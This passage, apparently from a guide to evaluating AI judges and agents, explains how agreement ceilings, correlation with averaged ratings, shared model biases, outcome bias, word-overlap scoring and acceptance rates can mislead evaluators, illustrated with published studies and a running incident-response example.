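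JEV's score of about 80% beat the human figure of 75.2%, but much of that lead comes from how agreement is calculated. If every pair had received exactly two judgements, any model would have matched one of the two whenever they differed. The highest possible score would then be halfway between 75.2% and 100%, or 87.6%, which is close to the actual maximum. On the same assumption, about 12 of JEV's 80 points come from pairs on which people disagreed, where any model would score the same. The other 68 points mean that JEV matched people on about 90% of the pairs on which they agreed. This 90% is a more useful measure of the model, and it leaves room for improvement.

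The ceiling also makes it hard to choose between judges. Nine models each matched between 74% and 82% of all 460 human judgements in that study, and Denney and DiGiuseppe caution that differences of a few points are small compared with the raters' own disagreement.

### Testing whether a judge could replace a reviewer

A fairer comparison gives the judge and a reviewer the same task, which is to match the rest of the panel. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues developed, does this in four steps:

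1. Leave one reviewer out.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and the absent reviewer match the remaining reviewers. A tie counts for both.
3. Test statistically whether the judge does at least as well as the absent reviewer, after allowing it a small margin because it is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

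In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied the test to the grading of 631 German-language answers written by students of economics, medicine and related subjects. Two to five people had rated each answer. The researchers tried 15 language models with many prompts, and the best combination passed the test on 90 of 103 criteria. On 91 criteria, that combination could replace one human rater without lowering the group's agreement.

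Those results are encouraging for this kind of grading. Most criteria were yes-or-no questions about what an answer contained, such as whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis, and matching other careful readers is a sensible goal for such questions. But the researchers tried about 50 or more combinations on each task, so the best one may have done well partly by luck. Anyone who picks a judge this way should test it again on new items.

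The test can mislead on contested items. When the shop leaves out C, the remaining panel has two engineers and one customer-operations lead, so C is outvoted on items 7 to 9. A judge that copies A sides with the engineers and beats C on all three. When the shop leaves out A, the judge ties with A on every item. Whichever reviewer is left out, this judge does at least as well as that reviewer on every item, and so does a judge that copies C. Ten items are too few for a proper test, but both judges would pass with enough similar items.

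Replacing C with the copy of A would turn the ties on items 7 to 9 into three-to-one victories for the engineers and raise the panel's average agreement from 75% to 80%. A shop that looked only at agreement would think the judge had improved the panel, when it had removed half of the opposition. Baumartz and colleagues note more generally that the test measures alignment with the human group, not correctness.

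The shop could still use the test within each camp, for instance by checking whether the judge can stand in for one of the engineers. That takes at least three engineers, because if the judge replaces one of only two, just one is left to compare against.

### Why correlation with an average flatters a judge

Many researchers validate a judge by correlating its scores with the average of several people's scores. Averaging cancels out some of the differences between individuals, so almost anyone's scores correlate better with an average than with a single person's scores. In the incident example, A's ratings have an average correlation of 0.50 with those of the other three reviewers taken one at a time. The same ratings have a correlation of 0.64 with the average of those three reviewers' ratings.

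The effect grows with the size of the panel, and a study of business advice shows how large it can become. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge recommendations that another model had written for invented business problems. To check the judge, they asked 16 practising managers to rate ten of the cases from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria, including how well the recommendation met the stated constraints and how easy it was to carry out.

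The managers hardly agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.158 between pairs. The judge's correlation with the average of all 16 managers was 0.715. The researchers concluded that the judge aligned with the managers' overall opinion more consistently than the managers aligned with one another.

These two numbers aren't comparable, because one involves single managers and the other an average of 16. A formula closely related to Spearman–Brown converts between them:

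correlation with the average = c × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of people, r is the average correlation between two of them, and c is the rater's average correlation with one of them. With 16 managers and an r of 0.158, a rater's correlation with the managers' average rating is about 2.2 times c. The judge's 0.715 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 with a single manager. One manager's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. These estimates treat the managers as interchangeable. Whether ratings are compared with a single manager's or with the average, the judge's correlation is about twice a manager's, but in the published comparison it looks more than four times as high.

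The remaining lead resembles that of a majority-following judge in the incident example. A judge that perfectly reproduced the managers' shared view, with none of their individual quirks, would have a correlation of only about 0.40 with a single manager, the square root of 0.158. The judge came fairly close to that limit, which is good evidence that it picked up what the managers had in common, but this doesn't indicate who was right where they differed.

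Correlation also doesn't measure how strict the judge is. The managers gave an average score of 4.58, and the judge gave 3.53. Ozturk Birim and colleagues report that the judge came within one point of the managers' average 57.5% of the time. A judge that always answered 4 would have done so at least 79% of the time, because with an overall average of 4.58, at most about a fifth of the managers' averages can have been below 3.

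The researchers mainly used the judge to compare advice written with and without extra information, so how it ranks the advice matters more than how strictly it scores. The ranking's correlation with the managers' average was above 0.89 for justification and for respecting constraints, but 0.53 for how easily someone could carry out the advice. With only ten cases, a correlation of 0.53 could be due to chance.

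### Evaluators that answer different questions

Unlike the judge and reviewers in the comparisons so far, Im's judge and the database scoring on tau2-bench assessed different things. They agreed on only 56.2% of the 2,160 customer-service conversations, although the judge was highly consistent with itself. When they disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the database scoring failed.

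To find out what each method was measuring, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations on three separate axes, without seeing any evaluator's verdict:

- **Task:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse one it shouldn't grant?
- **Policy:** did the agent avoid breaking the company's rules?
- **Change:** did the agent change the customer's data when it should have, and leave the data alone when it shouldn't?

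An agent can meet some criteria and fail others in the same conversation. For example, if a customer confirms a permitted request and the agent applies it to the wrong item, the agent followed the policy but made the wrong change and failed the task.

The two annotators settled their disagreements in a meeting, and Im compared the final labels with several evaluators. One evaluator was a rule that checks only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. The last row of the table shows the score for answering "yes" every time. The figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

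| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Judge that reads the conversation | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| Same judge, with the policy document | 62% | 67% | 60% |
| Simple rule about changes | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| "Yes" every time | 57% | 69% | 56% |

Which evaluator agrees best with people depends on what the people were asked. Database scoring is the best evaluator in the table for task and change, but for policy, none of them does better than answering "yes" every time.

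People also found the policy question the hardest. The annotators' first labels agreed on 84% of conversations for task, 75% for change and 65% for policy. They then met to clarify the policy question, decided to judge only the final state of the data, and relabelled the conversations for policy. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.3 because both annotators had marked more conversations as compliant. The evaluators may therefore have done poorly on policy partly because the question is hard to answer consistently, even for two people with the same rulebook.

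The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. A much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the task labels 74% of the time when it read only the conversation, but it passed six of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had approved on every axis, and its agreement on task fell to 58%. Its pass rate would therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the agent.

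The study is limited because Im was one of the two annotators, both annotators worked for the same company, and all the judges came from one developer. When Im repeated the comparison using only the labels the annotators had independently agreed on, the results for task and change held up, but the evaluators ranked differently on policy.

This is a reason for the shop to ask a judge separate questions. On item 7, it could ask whether the rollback would restore the checkout, whether it would break the director's rule about unsaved orders, and whether ten minutes of sales are worth 40 orders. The shop can check the first two answers, but for the third it can only find out whose priorities the answer resembles.

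### Models agree with one another more than with people

Comparing a judge with a second model is faster than comparing it with people, but it can go wrong. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows how. The study tests AI systems that propose research questions in astronomy from papers published before a cutoff date. Raters then read abstracts of later papers and decide whether researchers went on to answer each question, make progress on it, pose it without settling it, or ignore it.

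Seven raters labelled the same 90 questions. Two were human, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, and five were language models.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The non-expert and the professional team | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The two newest models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the professional team. Mao warns that using one model to validate the other would have overstated the judge's reliability threefold. The two models came from different companies, so validating a judge with another company's model doesn't solve the problem.

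The low figure for human agreement comes from one pair of raters with different levels of expertise, and two astronomers might have agreed more. Mao mainly blames the four labels for leaving too much room for interpretation. But vague labels don't explain why the models settled on the same interpretation when the people didn't.

Two judges that share a cautious default will also agree often, even if they haven't noticed the same things. The highest kappa between any two raters was 0.71, between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. These models rarely used the label "answered", choosing it two and four times in 90, while GPT-4.1 chose it 25 times. An evaluator can detect a shared default by counting how often each judge uses each label.

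Baumartz and colleagues cite two studies of grading that found the same pattern. In one, 11 language models grading short answers in mathematics and English agreed with each other more than the human raters did. In the other, four models agreed only moderately with people and much more with each other.

Seven models judged pairs of survey explanations about interest rates. They matched the majority of the other models on 87% to 95% of pairs, and matched people's judgements 74% to 82% of the time. These results seem to offer further support, but the comparison is less fair because the first range compares each model with a majority and the second compares it with individual people. As with the managers, this difference alone would produce a gap.

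### When a panel of models gives false assurance

Some teams use several judges and take a vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 20% of items, the majority is wrong on only about 10%. If they all err on the same items, the majority is wrong on 20%, and the unanimous votes make the wrong verdicts look more certain.

The benefit depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If that correlation is ρ, averaging k equally good judges reduces error only as much as this number of independent ones:

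effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and a thousand are worth less than 1.7.

Im gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 the full tau2-bench conversations, each with and without the policy document, which made four judges. They passed 10, 11, 9 and 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. They raised only four objections in total, so a vote could have caught at most two of the 11, even if a tie counted as a failure. The simple rule about changes caught all 11 because it used information the judges didn't have, so adding a different kind of evidence helped more than adding judges would have.

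A panel of models is most misleading where people disagree for good reasons. Suppose five model judges all reject the rollback on item 7, while the shop's reviewers split two against two. The unanimous vote makes the question look settled, but the judges' agreement may simply reflect customer operations' priorities, perhaps because the models were all trained on a lot of advice about never losing customers' data.

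The shop can test for this by checking whether its judges disagree on the same items as its reviewers. If the judges are as unanimous on items 7 to 9 as on items 1 to 6, the shop can't use their agreement to predict which recommendations people would dispute. In that case, it still has good reason to send an item to a person when the judges split, but not to skip human review when they agree.

### Checks that don't rely on agreement

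An evaluator can also change the evidence so that the right verdict is known in advance. For each question, Mao gave the main judge, GPT-4.1, the later papers retrieved for a different question, so the correct verdict was always that researchers had ignored the question being judged. The share of questions judged to have received some attention fell from 74% to 20%. The drop shows that the judge was using the evidence, but the remaining 20% were errors.

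The shop could test the judge by pairing item 1's recommendation to restart the service with records from a night when the service had plenty of memory. If the judge still accepts the restart, it is responding to how sensible the advice sounds. All four reviewers would presumably reject the restart in that case, so the test works even if they disagree about priorities.

A judge's ratings can also depend on how its labels are worded. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions the same, the judge's new ratings agreed with its old ones at a kappa of only 0.57. Rerunning the unchanged prompt gave a kappa above 0.9. Evidently, the connotations of words such as "answered" affected the ratings as well as the definitions did, so the shop should settle the wording of its form before validating a judge and validate it again after any change.

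A judge's comparisons may be sound even when its absolute scores are doubtful. Mao compared systems using three judges, and the main result held with all of them. Some smaller differences disappeared with the weaker judges, but none reversed. The shop can't assume that its choice between the current agent and the rival, which differ only on items 7 to 9, would be as stable. A judge that copies A would score the current agent higher and a judge that copies C would score the rival higher, even though both reach the agreement ceiling.

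## Checking ratings against tests and later outcomes

The checks so far have compared the shop's ratings only with other ratings. The shop also wants to know whether the recommendations its reviewers accept work out better than the ones they reject.

### Whether approval predicts results

Forecasting tournaments allow a direct test, because forecasters explain their predictions in writing and later events show how accurate those predictions were. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations from a tournament on world events. Raters who had made their own forecasts on the same questions scored each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the tournament's training.

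Pairs of raters agreed weakly, with an average kappa of 0.24, and an explanation's average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy. The raters generally recognised good features, such as facts, and bad ones, such as gut feeling, but weighted them wrongly. They rated long explanations much more highly, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but it barely affected the ratings. The raters may have missed some of it because they couldn't see the forecasts, whereas the language model that measured these features scored each explanation together with its forecast.

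Ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy when averaged over many explanations. For 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, the correlation between average rating and overall accuracy was 0.40. In a second dataset, where raters judged how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts, the correlation was 0.19 even for single explanations. The shop should therefore compare approval with results over many incidents, and check whether its reviewers simply prefer agents that write more.

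A proposal can also seem better before it is carried out than after. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea from either a language model or a human expert, spending an average of 103 hours on it. Experts had already rated the ideas, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, ratings of the AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while ratings of the human ideas stayed at 4.8.

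Within each group, correlations between scores before and after the work ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, a correlation must be at least 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so we can't rule out a modest link. The fall in the AI ideas' scores is clearer evidence that the first reviewers had been too generous to them. The later scores are also opinions, though these reviewers could see experimental results.

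### Why outcomes can mislead

The shop can observe only the outcome of the action it takes. If it rolls back the checkout software on item 7, it can count the lost orders but can't see how the evening would have gone if it had waited. And if it carries out only the recommendations its reviewers accept, it never learns whether the rejected ones would have worked.

The outcome of a decision doesn't always match its quality. If sound rollbacks end an outage 90% of the time, unsound ones end it 60% of the time, and half of the agent's rollbacks are sound, then 40% of the rollbacks that work are unsound. Averaging over many incidents reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. The shop would need about 200 incidents per agent to distinguish one that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

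Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well. This was true even of people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

In a more recent study, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in six short cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave a good or bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or below meant insufficient. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* found that 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases.

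The shop should collect its ratings before anyone knows the outcomes, and store the outcomes separately. If reviewers rate a rollback after hearing that it failed, their ratings will match the outcome partly because they already knew it.

### The recorded fix as an answer key

The records of past incidents show what the engineers did, so they seem to offer a ready-made gold label. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) used a gold label to compare two ways of running a small language model. One system prompted the model once for a diagnosis, a plan and a risk assessment, and the other prompted it for each in a separate step. Both worked on the same invented outage, in which a login service called auth-service started failing after a new release.

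The reference answer was "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". A program scored each recommended action's correctness by the share of those nine words it contained:

overlap = number of reference words in the action / number of words in the reference

An overlap of at least 70% scores 1, 50% to 69% scores 0.75, 30% to 49% scores 0.5, 10% to 29% scores 0.25, and anything lower scores 0. Applying the formula to some possible recommendations shows the problem:

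| Recommendation | Reference words | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 | 4 of 9 | 0.50 |
| Do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 | 5 of 9 | 0.75 |
| Restart auth-service to free connections | 2 of 9 | 0.25 |
| Disable the new login code | 0 of 9 | 0 |

Advice against the recorded fix scores higher than the fix itself because the advice includes the word "deployment". Switching off the faulty code might end the outage with less disruption than a rollback, but it gets no points and falls under "unrelated or harmful" in the scoring guide.

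The three-step system averaged 0.42 for correctness, compared with 0.003 for the single request. Drammeh combined correctness with scores for feasibility and specific detail, and classed 100% of the three-step system's outputs and 1.7% of the single request's as actionable. The single request mostly produced vague advice such as "investigate recent changes", so the three-step system was probably more useful here. But in the prompts as printed, only the three-step version includes v2.3.0, one of the words that earn credit.

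The study's 348 trials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them used the same outage, and 116 simulated a person reading dashboards and produced no recommendations. No engineer checked the scores. Drammeh acknowledges that scoring by matching words could reward a rollback at a bad time, such as peak traffic, and plans to have 10 to 15 engineers rate a sample.

Microsoft had already found the same problem with real incidents. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' suggestions with the recorded fixes for 1,780 incidents. One model, CodeBERT, gave only two different suggestions across all of them, yet it scored higher than the much larger Davinci on BLEU-4, a common measure of word overlap (6.02 versus 5.54).

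The researchers then asked 25 engineers to rate suggestions for incidents they had resolved. CodeBERT averaged 1.52 out of 5 for correctness, and Davinci averaged 3.04. The engineers could pick the best of five suggestions from Davinci but saw only one from CodeBERT, which explains some of the gap. Correlations between the overlap measures and the engineers' ratings ranged from −0.42 to 0.62, so the measures did not reliably predict what the engineers found useful.

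Even a program that understood meaning perfectly would solve only part of this problem. The recorded fix is what somebody chose with the time, tools and priorities they had during the incident. On item 2, the shop added storage, but deleting old files might have worked just as well. On item 7, the recorded fix would be "rolled back" if A had made the decision and "waited" if C had. Sometimes the recorded fix is the third thing the engineers tried, or the service recovered by itself while they were trying it.

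The record is more useful for checking the cause of an outage, which has one correct answer, than for checking the recommended action. The shop can treat the recorded fix as one acceptable action and ask reviewers about any recommendation that differs from it.

### Replaying incidents and running tests

In a test copy of its system, the shop can cause the same fault twice and try a different fix each time. It can then compare the outcomes of both fixes, whereas in the live system it would see the outcome of only one. Coding benchmarks work in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source software project, then runs automated tests on the agent's code.

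A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, may reject code that passes the tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, didn't tell them who had written each one. It estimates that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written, which the tests weren't meant to detect. Other changes broke something else or failed to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught.

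METR also checked the maintainers by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points without it.

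The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes at the same rate as good human ones, and never accept a bad change. The 68% doesn't show that individual maintainers are inconsistent, because someone else may have made the original decision, under older standards. The maintainers considered about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

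The AI models also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current agents may well do better. The shop can still test its reviewers on known cases. If its engineers approve only two-thirds of the fixes that worked for them last year, an agent whose fixes they approve 60% of the time may be doing well.

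Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they fail code that works. Others check too little and pass incomplete code. OpenAI explains that the projects' developers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. As with the recorded fix, judging work by such a test can penalise a valid solution that differs from the developers' own.

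The shop can use a replay to find out whether a restart frees memory or how long a rollback takes, but not how many customers would give up after losing a full basket, because simulated customers behave however the programmer assumed they would.

### Trying recommendations in live incidents

When reviewers consider two actions acceptable, the shop can choose between them at random. For example, each time a disk is nearly full, the shop could randomly choose to add storage or delete old files, then compare how often the disk fills up again within a month of each action. Si and colleagues likewise used random assignment so that researchers couldn't pick the ideas they liked best.

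The shop can also use the coin tosses to evaluate an agent it has never used. It asks the agent what it would have recommended in each incident, keeps the incidents in which the coin picked that action, and averages their outcomes. With two options, this uses about half of the incidents.

The shop can only choose at random among actions it is willing to take, so random choice can't test whether reviewers are right to reject the restart on item 5. It is also slow for rare faults. On items like 7, it would give better estimates of the orders lost and minutes saved, but A and C already accept the same estimates and still disagree.

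A safer option is to run the agent silently. The agent receives live data and records its recommendations, but nobody sees them or carries them out. Drammeh suggests a pilot of this kind lasting two to four weeks. The shop could measure how quickly the agent responds, how often it recommends what the engineers do, and whether it would have broken a hard limit. When the agent and the engineers differ, though, the shop sees only the result of the engineers' choice. It also can't test the later steps of the agent's plan, because the engineers' first action has already changed the situation.

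### Acceptance and override rates

Once people can see an agent's advice, the shop can count how often they accept, edit or override it. These figures take almost no effort to collect but are hard to interpret. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. An AI system questioned patients in a chat and suggested a diagnosis and treatment before the physician's video call, and the study compared its suggestions with the physicians' decisions.

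The suggestions matched the physicians' decisions in 56.8% of visits, but that isn't an acceptance rate, because physicians had to scroll down to see the suggestions and nobody knows how often they did. A match could mean that a physician followed the advice or reached the same conclusion without reading it. Not all of the remaining 43.2% were overrides, since a different dose or one extra laboratory test counted as a mismatch.

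Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 visits where the AI's recommendations didn't match the treating physician's decisions, and a sample of 85 where they did. Weighted to represent all 461 visits, their ratings were optimal for the AI's recommendations in 77.1% of visits and for the treating physicians' decisions in 67.1%. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits, the treating physician in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest.

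K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study. Its employees helped extract and analyse the data and took part in the adjudication. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic in a joint venture with K Health. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. Zeltzer and colleagues state that K Health didn't influence the conclusions, but the adjudicators could tell which recommendations came from the AI, so any preference for it could have affected their scores.

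The rating scale may also have favoured the AI. Treatment had to follow medical guidelines to count as optimal, and the developers had built rules from such guidelines into the system. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to give full advice. But the AI gave its advice before the video call, so that advice couldn't reflect anything the patient revealed later.

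The adjudicators often disagreed too. Two of them scored each visit, and a third joined when their scores for either side were more than one level apart on the four-level scale. This happened in 114 of the 199 mismatches. The reported kappa of 0.756 measures agreement in the final scores, which followed a discussion in those 114 cases, so it is weak evidence of how well the adjudicators agreed independently. Nobody followed up the patients, so the study shows which recommendations physicians preferred but not which ones made people better.

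The shop can make its own figures more informative by recording whether the engineer opened the recommendation, what they changed and why, and whether anyone later reversed the action. In a sample of less urgent incidents, it could ask engineers to write down their own plan before they see the agent's. Edits deserve particular attention because they can reveal options that an accept-or-reject form would not record, as when an engineer changes "roll back now" to "save the open orders, then roll back."

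Even carefully recorded acceptance rates depend on who is on call. If A had been on call for the ten incidents, the current agent's acceptance rate would be 70% and the rival's 60%. These rates would be reversed if C had been on call. A shop that tried one agent in March and the other in April could end up choosing between them based on who was on call each month.
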